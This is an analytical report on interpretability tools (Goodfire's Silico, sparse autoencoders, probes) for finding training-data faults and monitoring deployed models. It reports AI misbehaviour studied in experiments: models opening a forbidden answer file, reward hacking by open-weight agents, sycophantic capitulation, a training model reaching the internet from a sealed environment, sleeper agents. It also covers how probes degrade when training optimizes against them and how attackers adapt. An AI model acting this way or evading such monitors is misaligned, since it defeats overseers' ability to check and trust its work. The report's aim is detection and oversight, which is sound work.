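Goodfire built Silico for its own research and launched it as a product in April 2026. The company describes it as a shared workspace with an agent that plans experiments, runs them and returns the results. In the handgun case, such an agent could search for features, turn them up and down, and compare the answers. Silico also offers a health check for problems such as undertraining or features that have collapsed into one another.

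In June Goodfire said it was building the data search into Silico as well. In the version it released for Dolci, a user can start from a type of prompt or a concept and see the clusters of pairs where training should have the most effect. A language model summarizes each cluster. According to Goodfire, Silico's agent can also write new training examples to correct a fault.

The customer still has to decide what counts as a fault, since a publisher of crime novels might want a model that doesn't refuse to write dark fiction. Silico costs $1,000 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution, and the customer also has to supply the model and the data and pay for retraining.

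Goodfire promises on its website to take AI training "from alchemy to precision engineering". The researcher Leonard Bereska replied that the result is more precise "alchemy". Goodfire's own experiments partly support his view. The company can measure what is in a dataset quite precisely, but choosing a repair still takes a lot of trial and error. For example, inoculation prompting worked well on faults that Bhalla and colleagues had planted, but it helped so rarely with refusals of harmful requests that they dropped it from those experiments.

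### Predicting what preference data will do

Bhalla and colleagues wanted to find faults before training. They trained an SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning, ran Dolci's roughly 260,000 pairs through it, and predicted which groups of features DPO would make more or less active. They then ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after. The predictions had an R² of 0.9 (1 would be perfect) for changes across the whole dataset and 0.58 for changes tied to a particular kind of prompt. Many of these prompt clusters contained about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to have a noticeable effect.

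The test prompts came from Dolci, and the same SAE produced both the predictions and the measurements. The 0.9 therefore describes how well the method predicts feature changes on familiar prompts, not the share of real faults it would catch.

Besides the compliance with harmful requests, the search found pairs that led the model to flatter users who asked pseudo-profound physics questions, to add links, nearly always invented, on sensitive topics, and to recognise which benchmark a question came from. One cluster, which testers would have been unlikely to look for, consisted of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish.

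Repairing these faults was harder. Bhalla and colleagues tested ways to improve the handling of harmful requests in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and changing the reward worked most consistently. It increased refusals of harmful requests, mostly without increasing refusals of harmless ones, and kept much of the general improvement from DPO. The best repair reduced the physics flattery, fan fiction, benchmark recognition and invented links on average, but only the reduction in links was statistically significant, and it was partial. Removing matching pairs did not eliminate the fan fiction, perhaps because the earlier fine-tuning data contained a larger cluster of similar stories.

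They also planted a fault by rewriting responses to 5% of the prompts so that they mentioned goblins. After training, the model mentioned goblins in about half its answers on one set of tests, and every repair they tried reduced this substantially. This is good evidence that the repairs can work, though a planted fault with its own vocabulary is easier to isolate than a tendency to flatter.

SAEs were useful in the search because nobody had to name a behaviour in advance, which training a probe would have required. Their advantage was smaller for repairs. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one formatting habit at a time, such as bold text or emoji, and measured the result by searching for the relevant characters. Linear probes trained on a single habit also reduced the others, as probes for style in general would. SAE features were more selective but reduced the target habit less, perhaps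 because the SAE had split "bold" into several features and the researchers had used only some of them.

The obvious alternative to the search is to have a language model read the data and list what looks suspicious. Goodfire argues that the language model would have to guess what the trained model will learn, while features come from the trained model itself. That is plausible, but Goodfire reports comparisons between ways of repairing faults, not ways of finding them, so it remains unclear how many of these clusters a cheap language model would have found. Standard tests of harmful compliance detect the handgun fault without either method, and the SAE's contribution was to identify the pairs behind it.

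In September 2026 Ai2 published its own account of the project. Goodfire had needed the individual chosen and rejected responses, checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from between the training stages, and recipes for repeating each stage, all of which Ai2 makes public. Ai2's account is some evidence because the institute knows the data, but it is not an independent replication because Goodfire ran the tests.

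*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford and Columbia, is the most informative outside work on the same data. It concerns a fault that nobody could trace to particular examples. The researchers asked Olmo 3 7B factual questions and then told it that its correct answers were wrong. The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards. Yet only 11 examples in the dataset had a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in wrongly. Removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs identified by a probe made little difference.

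The cause seems to be the models that wrote the responses. In about half the data, a large Qwen model wrote every chosen response and a tiny one wrote every rejected response, and the large one gave in 22.5 times as often. A model trained on those pairs gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the chosen and rejected labels were swapped. Over 15 training runs with different pairs of writer models, the ratio between the two writers' rates predicted the trained model's rate with an R² of 0.76. A team can measure that ratio by prompting the two writers, without examining any model's internals.

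Using Llama and other tests, Bhalla and colleagues had found that DPO barely changed general sycophancy. The two findings are compatible, but together they suggest that searching the data can miss a large change that a well-designed conversation test would detect.

### Reducing hallucinations with probes

Goodfire's marketing heavily features its work on hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. In its February 2026 funding announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the company claims to have cut them by half. Its website puts the reduction at 58%, and the cost per intervention at about one ninetieth that of using a language model as a judge.

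In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B questions that call for long factual answers, from a set of about 20,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, picked out the factual claims and checked them by web search. The researchers used these labels to train one probe to locate claims in Gemma's activations and another to estimate whether a claim was false. When the system flagged a claim, it prompted Gemma to keep, withdraw or correct the claim. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's grades, scored the withdrawals and corrections. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then made high-scoring attempts more likely. The scoring probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so Gemma could not raise its score just by shifting its activations.

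The 58% breaks down into three parts:

- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer while the model was still writing, which seems to have made the rest of the answer more careful.
- 13 points came from the corrections themselves.

A customer who took only the trained model would therefore get a 10% reduction in hallucinations. The rest of the reduction requires running the probes and corrections on every answer, and the headline figure also depends on generating 32 candidate corrections and choosing the best. Without reinforcement learning, Gemma with the same monitoring and with corrections inserted as it wrote reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%, about half the total gain. The full system caught only 56% of hallucinations and dealt properly with 58% of those, or about a third of the total.

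The cost comparison is also narrow. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimated that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. The smaller figure covers running the reward system but not buying the Gemini labels needed to create the probes. Gemma would be a much cheaper judge than Gemini, but the probes beat it by nearly 15 percentage points at choosing among 256 candidate corrections. A small text classifier trained on Gemini's labels would be a harder baseline to beat and an obvious option for an engineering team to try.

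The system contained no SAE, so this is evidence of demand for probes and for skill in designing rewards. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, which could have rewarded agreement with Gemini's mistakes. The researchers audited the labels by hand, but Goodfire ran the evaluation itself. Scores on most general benchmarks hardly changed, but the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The drop is small, but it doesn't quite fit the website's claim of no degradation.

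### Rewarding a model for how it reaches an answer

Training usually rewards a right answer regardless of how the model got it. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Goodfire, November 2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues add a penalty based on the model's activations.

In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B had to solve arithmetic puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only the range the target lay in, and included an instruction not to open a second file that contained the target. The model could always solve the puzzle without opening the file, because the target was always the lowest number in the range. Within ten updates of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it every time.

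The researchers then used a direction in the activations associated with cheating. They scored each attempt by how many standard deviations it lay above the average of a group of 32 along this direction, and subtracted up to 0.4 times that score from the reward. A perfect solution earned 1 point, and an attempt two standard deviations above the average could lose 0.8. Peeking almost disappeared, and the model solved 96% to 98% of puzzles honestly. The effect carried over to chess puzzles that the model had not trained on, which had a forbidden solution file. On these, the version with ordinary training peeked 99% of the time, and the penalised versions at most 0.4%.

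However, any log would show that a model had opened a forbidden file. Fel and colleagues tried discarding the attempts in which the model did so, but this prevented cheating in only one run out of three. They did not report the simplest alternative, deducting points whenever the log shows the file being opened. The experiment therefore shows that an internal penalty can work, but not that this task needed one. Simple probe penalties were less successful in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), where models still learned to cheat in most runs.

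Their experiment on sycophancy makes a better case for looking inside. They took up the problem that Blank and colleagues had found in Olmo's data, where there were no bad examples to remove. First they computed a sycophancy direction as a difference of means. During DPO they then penalised

(g × z)²

where z is the activation's component along that direction and g is how strongly the model's preference for the chosen response depends on it. This is close to the formula for feature attribution, turned into a training penalty. In models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, it reduced sycophancy while preserving general abilities, and in the 7-billion model sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO. Filtering the data, subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward and inoculation prompting did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces the good effects of training along with the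 bad.

Blank and colleagues' results suggest that a team could also generate new preference data with a less sycophantic writer. But the team would have to replace a large dataset, and the new writer might be worse in other ways. If the internal penalty works as well on other models, it would take less work.

A test on chest X-rays used SAEs, unlike the puzzles and the sycophancy experiment. A classifier had to recognise a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a drain. In the training images, all the patients with a collapsed lung, and no others, had a drain, so a model could get every training label right by looking for the drain. Fel and colleagues trained an SAE on the activations of an image model and had Claude Opus 5.5 judge which features looked like irrelevant cues. Claude picked out drains, electrode leads and text printed at the image border.

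Accuracy on the worst of the four patient groups was 33% with ordinary training and 56% with training on balanced data. Several variants that penalised reliance on the features the agent had chosen matched or exceeded the balanced result. Each group in the test set had only 25 patients, so a single patient changed a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The agent saw no drain labels, but the researchers used them to balance the 600 images from which they computed the directions to penalise, which a hospital could not have done if it had never thought of drains.

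Training a model against a probe can also make that probe less reliable. In one variant of the puzzle experiment, training could adjust the activations directly to lower the probe's score, and the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%. A newly trained probe reached 97% to 98% accuracy. A team using the method should therefore keep fresh labelled examples and retrain its probes.

Harry Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, for TIME, that the models in these tests were about one three-hundredth the size of frontier systems. Goodfire expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would help, but frontier training also involves longer and more varied tasks. Naomi Saphra of Boston University told Booth that the method "could be a breakthrough", depending partly on whether the gains justify the human effort needed to identify and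 interpret a model's internal patterns. Her opinion is informed, since she had commented on the manuscript, but it doesn't replace replication by another team. Goodfire has published code, which should make replication easier.

### What engineering teams do by default

Most teams debug a model without examining its internals. They run tests, read logs, guess at a cause, change the data or the prompt, and train again. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which this worked. After the launch of GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Usage logs later showed that the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs with and without creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.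 The company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data.

OpenAI has SAEs and people who know how to use them, but in its account of the investigation it mentions only counts, comparisons and searches. These were enough because the fault involved a word that could be searched for, "goblin", but they were slow. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025 and had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so it had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the goblins. A reliable prediction before training would have been useful.

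Outside methods are getting faster too. In *No Second Run* (2026), AI agents found repetitive answers in a newly trained model and traced them through more than 30 stages of data processing to the defects that caused them. A product like Silico probably has to outperform such agents.

### Which faults justify looking inside

A fault that shows up in particular words, formats or actions rarely justifies hiring a specialist in activation steering or sparse autoencoders, because searching the text or logs will find both the behaviour and the examples behind it. A known risk with a good test doesn't justify the hire either, unless the team has failed to find the cause in the data. Retraining on a corrected dataset is often cheaper than hiring someone to explain the old model.

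Internal methods are more useful when a behaviour comes from the dataset as a whole, as sycophancy did in Olmo, because there are no particular examples to delete. They also suit shortcuts that fit every training label, such as the chest drains, where ordinary training gives the model no reason to prefer the right cue. Before an expensive training run, searching for behaviours that nobody thought to test may be worthwhile even if it finds only a few. Where checking an answer takes a lot of resources, as with factual claims, a probe can provide a reward using fewer, though a team should try a text classifier first.

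All of this requires control of the weights, both to read the activations and to retrain the model once the cause is known. A company that rents a closed model could at most run its own fine-tuning data through an open-weight model's SAE and look for suspicious clusters, but the features would come from a different model, so the predictions might not carry over.

A company that downloads Llama can find and suppress a feature linked to a fault, but it cannot trace the fault to Meta's training data, which it does not have. It can trace only the faults that its own fine-tuning introduced. The natural customers for the whole procedure are therefore organisations that train models, or do substantial further training on them, and keep their data and earlier checkpoints.

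## Watching models while they are in use

A company that cannot retrain its model can still monitor it for problems. A common method is to have a second language model read the conversations, which can double the cost of a service if that model is as capable as the first. A probe costs far less because it reuses the main model's activations. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Rakuten have all used probes, so the evidence of real use is stronger for monitoring than for steering.

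### Building a monitor

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on an open-weight model and wants to know when the agent cheats, for instance by editing a test so that broken code passes. To train a probe to detect this, an engineer first collects sessions and has people or a stronger model label them as honest or cheating. The honest sessions should include some that look suspicious, such as an agent correcting a test that was wrong. Otherwise the probe may learn to flag every edit to a test file.

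Google DeepMind had the same difficulty with its cyberattack probes for Gemini, because security professionals ask much the same questions as attackers. Kramár and colleagues had experts label attack requests and harmless lookalikes, such as a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. They added ordinary chat and coding traffic with personal information removed. They took the training portion of this traffic from one Google product and the test portion from another, because a probe in a live service has to work on data it wasn't trained on.

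The engineer then runs the sessions through the model, stores the activations from a middle layer and fits the probe to the labels. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. Choosing the best version typically lowered the error by only 0.3 percentage points. Changing from the simplest design to the best one lowered it by 3.9 points, so an engineer's time is better spent on the probe's design than on repeated training runs.

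Next comes the threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2. Suppose a higher threshold would cut false alarms on ordinary traffic from 1% to 0.7% but raise missed attacks from 8% to 10%. The weighted sum would change by

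50 × (−0.3) + 5 × 2 = −5

so they would accept the higher threshold. A service with fewer users and more dangerous requests might choose other weights and end up with a different threshold for the same probe.

Finally, the engineer installs the probe beside the live model and decides what should happen when it fires. Google's design is a cascade, in which a cheap check handles the clear cases and an expensive one handles the rest. It uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, on the probe's score s:

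- If s ≤ τ₁, the system treats the request as harmless.
- If s ≥ τ₂, it treats the request as an attack.
- If s lies between them, a language model reads the request and decides.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Averaging a probe's score over all the tokens works badly when the prompt is long. Suppose each token of an attack request scores 4 and each ordinary token scores −1. A request of 100 tokens with 50 ordinary tokens around it averages about 2.3, well into the range for an attack. If the same request is in a prompt with 900,000 tokens of code, a size that users of coding tools send, the average is −0.999, compared with −1 for the code alone.

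Kramár and colleagues solved this by averaging over a sliding window of ten tokens, giving more weight to the tokens the probe has learned to treat as relevant, and taking the highest window average as the score. The request in the example then scores 4 no matter how much code surrounds it. They compared this probe with the averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized Google model, prompted to classify the same requests.

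| | Averaging probe | Sliding-window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

Taking the highest score can cause false alarms on long prompts, because every extra token is another chance for a stray high value. One design that used the highest-scoring individual tokens instead of windows flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Training on long prompts gave a slightly lower overall error than using the sliding window, but training cost 22 times as much.

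On the weighted measure, Flash still had a slightly lower error than the sliding-window probe (2.04% against 2.64%), but the probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. The best cascade sent about 8% of requests to Flash, and sending more raised the error again. The margins of uncertainty are wide and overlap for most of these combinations, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

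These results informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. However, the tests covered users' requests but not the model's answers, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### Why most alarms are false

Because bad sessions are usually rare, even a false-alarm rate of a few per cent can produce more false alarms than correct ones. In October 2026 Goodfire launched monitors on Baseten, a service that hosts AI models for other companies. Press accounts give two pairs of figures: 94% of bad cases caught with 8.7% false alarms, and 93% caught with 5.5%. One monitor at one threshold cannot produce both pairs on the same test, so a buyer would need to know which data and threshold each pair describes.

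Suppose one session in 1,000 is bad. A million sessions then contain 1,000 bad ones and 999,000 good ones. With the second pair of figures, the monitor catches 930 of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 5.5% of the good ones, or about 54,900. The share of flags that are right is

930 / (930 + 54,945) ≈ 1.7%

With the first pair it is lower still.

| | 93% caught, 5.5% false alarms | 94% caught, 8.7% false alarms |
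|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions flagged | 930 | 940 |
| Good sessions flagged | 54,945 | 86,913 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.7% | 1.1% |

If the two pairs were two settings of the same monitor, switching to the more sensitive one would catch 10 more bad sessions and add about 32,000 false flags. Few companies would want that, and none could block a user's session based only on a flag from either setting. A second stage has to check the flags before anyone acts on them.

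The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common bad sessions are. If half of all sessions were bad, about 94% of flags from the monitor with 5.5% false alarms would be correct, even without a second stage. The share also depends more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. At the rates Google's sliding-window probe achieved on short prompts, again with one bad session in 1,000, about 12% of flags would be correct. Google's probe and Goodfire's monitors were tested differently, so these figures don't show which is better, but they do show why Kramár and colleagues put so much weight on ordinary traffic.

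The second stage also raises the cost of monitoring. The claimed cost of the Baseten monitors is about $185 per million exchanges, less than a thousandth of the roughly $200,000 it costs to have an outside model read them all. If each session is one exchange and the outside model reads only the 55,875 that the monitor flags, at 20 cents each, it costs about $11,175. This brings the whole system to about $11,360 per million, which is about 18 times cheaper than reading everything, or about 11 times cheaper with the higher false-alarm rate. These savings are still large, but nearly all of the remaining cost comes from checking false alarms. Halving the false-alarm rate would save the customer over $5,000 per million exchanges, compared with $185 from making the probe free, so skilled work on a monitor is mostly worth paying for when it reduces false alarms.

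How much the second stage helps depends on how well it separates the remaining bad sessions from the false alarms. Suppose it confirms 90% of the bad sessions, or 837, and clears 98% of the false alarms. About 1,100 false alarms would then reach a human reviewer, and about 43% of the cases that person sees would be real. But a language model may also misjudge the sessions that a probe gets wrong. In Google's test, Flash wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless security questions. At that rate, about 7,700 false alarms would reach the reviewer, and only one case in ten would be real.

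### Monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic was early to show that a probe can work with very little data. It tested probes on sleeper agents, which are models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Anthropic built the probes from small, generic datasets, one of which was a single pair of texts in which the assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is helpful. The probes distinguished prompts that triggered the misbehaviour from safe ones surprisingly well, although they were built without any information about the trigger. However, misbehaviour that researchers plant may be easier to detect than misbehaviour that training produces by accident.

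Booth reports that Anthropic now uses probes to flag possible chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks before an answer reaches the user. Like Google, it runs a probe first and sends suspicious cases to a language model. Its probes differ from Google's in that they read activations from every layer and look at the question together with the answer. Reading the answer helps when a question is ambiguous, but the monitor then has to run while the model is writing.

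OpenAI watches for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception or unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of monitoring that come before a person gets involved: probes, a language model that acts as reviewer, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company set its probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. It also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag.

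Diario TI's *OpenAI* explains that the company uses a random sample because it is still testing whether probes detect kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has anticipated. In the example with 93% detection, the probe misses 70 bad sessions in a million. A 5% sample of the unflagged sessions would contain about 47,200 sessions, of which three or four would be bad. Checking them would nearly double the reviewer's work and catch few bad sessions, but it would tell the company roughly how many it is missing, which it could not learn without some check of this kind.

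OpenAI does not rely on probes where the stakes are highest. It sends reinforcement learning runs for its most advanced models, and its staff's use of Codex, straight to the reviewer. In September 2026 the system detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed off. If that run followed the rules OpenAI now describes, the probes probably played no part in the detection. A developer that can afford to have a language model read everything benefits less from a cheap first stage.

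The figures companies publish rarely describe a whole monitoring system. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial examples of attacks, but not how many of those examples get through the later filters to a human reviewer. Buyers should ask for the detection rate of the whole system. If a probe catches 93% of bad sessions and a reviewer confirms 90% of those, the system catches about 84%.

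### What a probe responds to

A probe detects whatever separates the labelled examples, which may not be what its makers meant it to detect. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) examines this problem for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The researchers ran three of the most capable open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests for agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the test.

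They looked for a direction in the activations that accompanied the hacking, using simple artificial examples of code and the same difference of means used to make steering vectors. To find out what the direction represented, they searched ordinary internet text for passages that activated it strongly. One passage described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than to be fast in normal use. Another described a program that converted aerial photographs into maps and hid information in its images to use later. Both passages are about gaming a measure, though neither resembles the code examples.

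This is good evidence that the direction represents a general idea rather than a stylistic habit in the artificial code. Goodfire also reports that probes caught cases a language model missed when reading the agents' written reasoning, and that the probes worked well on data unlike their training data. Both findings matter to buyers because agents now produce more text than any company could have people read. Goodfire mentions an investigation at Anthropic that covered 481 million transcripts.

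The probe might raise false alarms, because the same evidence shows that the direction responds to text about cheating as well as to cheating itself. An agent that writes an essay on exam fraud, or reviews another program for dishonest tests, might set off the probe while doing honest work. Training the probe on such examples could help it distinguish the two, but collecting them requires someone who knows what kinds of honest work are likely to set it off.

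The numbers also depend on how reward hacking is defined. Goodfire includes copying a solution from memory when instructed not to, which most people would call cheating. But its description also includes models that recognise they are being tested and reason about hidden checks, which a customer might not mind if the resulting code works. A company that adopted the probe without examining its labels could receive many alarms about sessions it considers acceptable.

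Where hacking is this common, though, false alarms are a smaller problem, because a flag is usually right at a base rate of 50% or more. A team could therefore use the probe during training to pause a run or to find tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. It could also use the probe's score as a training reward. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let Goodfire's researchers analyse models during training runs, so Goodfire will have a chance to study such problems in larger systems.

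### Detecting personal data at Rakuten

The best-documented use of an SAE in a commercial product is a privacy filter. Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before passing the messages to outside model providers. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users* dates its partnership with Rakuten to 2024. The filter had to work in English and Japanese, run on every message and miss as little personal information as possible. For privacy reasons, the team could train it only on artificial messages.

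Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a "sidecar", a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B that processes each message in pieces of up to 128 tokens. The team converts the activations at its twelfth layer into 32,768 SAE features. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then labels each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

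Unlike Google, Rakuten needs a sidecar, because its filter has to act before the main model sees the message, and the outside providers would not have given Rakuten access to their activations anyway. It therefore has to run an extra model with 8 billion parameters on every message. The SAE's encoder adds less than 2% to that.

Probes that used SAE features did well on artificial test messages, as did some of the alternatives. But on Rakuten's real messages, which varied more in length and format, the SAE probes found more of the personal data than probes trained on raw activations, even the more elaborate ones that learn which tokens to attend to. The SAE probes' performance also dropped less when the team deliberately mislabelled some of the training data.

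The team also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than the sidecar, as a text classifier on the same artificial data. It matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal data, and beat them on a looser measure that required finding only half of the tokens. Goodfire says some customers should choose fine-tuning, but argues that with an SAE, a customer who already runs a sidecar can add detectors with almost no extra computation, without disturbing the existing ones, and can inspect the features to see what a detector responds to. That could be worth a good deal to a company with dozens of privacy and compliance rules, but a company with one rule would do better with the small classifier.

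Goodfire also compared the filter with language models that it prompted to find personal data. The filter cost about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. (Goodfire's customer story gives the first figure as a fifteenth.) Llama itself, when prompted to find the data, had an F1 score of 51% (the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are right and the share of personal data found). The SAE probe reading the same model's activations scored 96%. The activations evidently contained the information, but prompting did not extract it reliably. This supports using probes of any kind, and fine-tuning, more than it supports using SAEs.

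Rakuten put the SAE probes into production on its agent platform. Goodfire calls this the first known use of SAEs by a business to guard a language model. However, the customer story doesn't include a price, and the partners developed the filter on Ember, which is no longer on sale.

### Whether a monitor needs an SAE

Most of the evidence suggests that SAE probes do not outperform plain linear probes. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and announced that it would give them lower priority. Plain linear probes had recognised harmful intent in users' requests better than SAE probes did. The gap was especially wide on data unlike the training data, whereas Rakuten's SAE probes did best on such data.

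The result surprised Goodfire, which offers several possible explanations. The shift from artificial to real messages may have been larger than in earlier studies. Goodfire's SAE had fewer features relative to the size of the activations, which may stop a concept from splitting into many narrow features that a small training set cannot cover. The Rakuten probes labelled individual tokens, while the earlier studies classified whole prompts. Many of the messages were also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 handles less well than English. On English alone, raw activations worked better than SAE features, although that comparison used different SAEs and artificial data.

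The last point is the most useful to a buyer because it suggests that the advantage depends on the data. An SAE is trained without labels, so it could help where good labels are scarce or the examples are unlike real traffic. Other work gives this some support. Goodfire cites a 2024 study of code generation in which SAEs beat ordinary probes when data were limited. Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI found in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) that SAE-based probes did better than plain ones when little computing power was available for monitoring. When more was available, they preferred to give the model a prompt describing what to look for and then probe its activations.

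Even Goodfire has not treated the Rakuten result as a general rule. Its staff told Latent Space in February 2026 that classifiers built on SAE features sometimes did worse than classifiers on raw activations, including for harmful intent and personal data. Its reward-hacking work later that year started from a difference of means. Google's main comparison of probes for Gemini did not include an SAE probe, so it cannot show that SAEs would have done worse. But the team, which had some of the field's most experienced SAE researchers, evidently did not need one to build a working monitor.

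An engineering team should therefore start with a linear probe and a small fine-tuned classifier, test both on real traffic, and try an SAE only if both fail in ways that more labelled data cannot fix. For someone who wants a job building monitors, knowing how to choose training examples, set thresholds and read activations on a live service will be more useful than knowing how to train SAEs. But a hosting service such as Baseten can offer one team's probe to every customer that uses the same model, which would limit the number of these jobs.

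## Reading models built for science

A company can find out what a chat model can do, or change what it does, by writing to it in plain language. This is rarely possible with a model trained on DNA, cells, medical images or crystal structures. Such a model takes in a sequence or an image and produces a prediction or another sequence, and its makers may not know why its predictions are right.

A model's predictions may rest on an accident of the data. The chest X-ray classifier in Fel and colleagues' experiment looked for drains placed during treatment, and a model like that would fail on patients who hadn't been treated yet. Or the model may have found a real pattern that scientists have not described, which could be more valuable than the predictions. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* offers to trace a model's predictions to real biology or to artefacts, and to look for new hypotheses. Model owners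 mainly hope to save laboratory time, since testing a wrong idea on real samples is slow and expensive.

### Prima Mente and the Alzheimer's markers

Prima Mente is a neuroscience company founded in 2022, with a few dozen staff and its own laboratory. It trained its Pleiades models, the largest of which has 7 billion parameters, on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. Each token represents either one letter of DNA or a methyl group, a small chemical tag that helps switch genes on and off. These tags can change with disease even when the DNA sequence stays the same.

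Some of the data came from cell-free DNA, the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. A fragment carries the tags of the cell it came from, and its length is informative too. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, with 147 letters on each spool and a short linker between spools. Many fragments are therefore about 167 letters long, enough for one spool and some linker.

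To detect Alzheimer's disease, Prima Mente added a classifier that summarizes the activations for a patient's fragments by region of the genome, then combines those summaries into one for the patient. It trained the classifier on blood from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with a success rate of 89%, or 97% when combined with protein markers.

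But Prima Mente did not know which signals the model was using. According to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, Prima Mente had to narrow down thousands of candidates before it could test them in the laboratory and work towards approval by the FDA, the US regulator. Goodfire's researchers joined the team as it finished training the model.

In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire began with probes on the model's last layer. The probes predicted a fragment's methylation and length accurately but recovered less about its place in the genome. They showed what information the activations contained, but not whether the classifier used any of it.

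They then trained an SAE on the same layer and used feature attribution to find which features drove the diagnosis. Nine features, all strongly correlated with fragment length, accounted for most of the classifier's performance. The team had expected methylation to dominate because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers already used fragment length for early detection, but nobody had applied it systematically to Alzheimer's.

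The researchers also found that activations for fragments of increasing length form a U-shaped curve, which bends differently around certain lengths, including 167 letters. They suggest that the model represents these lengths especially precisely. This observation adds little, however, because Goodfire describes the curvature at 167 as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another.

Finally, the team tested fragment length without Pleiades. For each of 354 regions, they calculated seven statistics, such as the median length and the share of fragments too short to wrap a whole spool, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They repeated their selection procedure on 100 random resamples of the training group and kept the 11 measurements that it chose at least 90 times. They then used a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, to make the diagnosis from those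 11 measurements.

They tested this classifier on 25 people from a separate cohort, who differed from the training group in age and method of diagnosis. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
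| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types the fragments came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three, but the intervals overlap too much to tell from 25 people whether it is better than methylation. The team also tried several combinations on the same 25 people, which tends to inflate the best score. The final classifier scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset. Goodfire reads this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, though a classifier that failed on unfamiliar data would give the same result.

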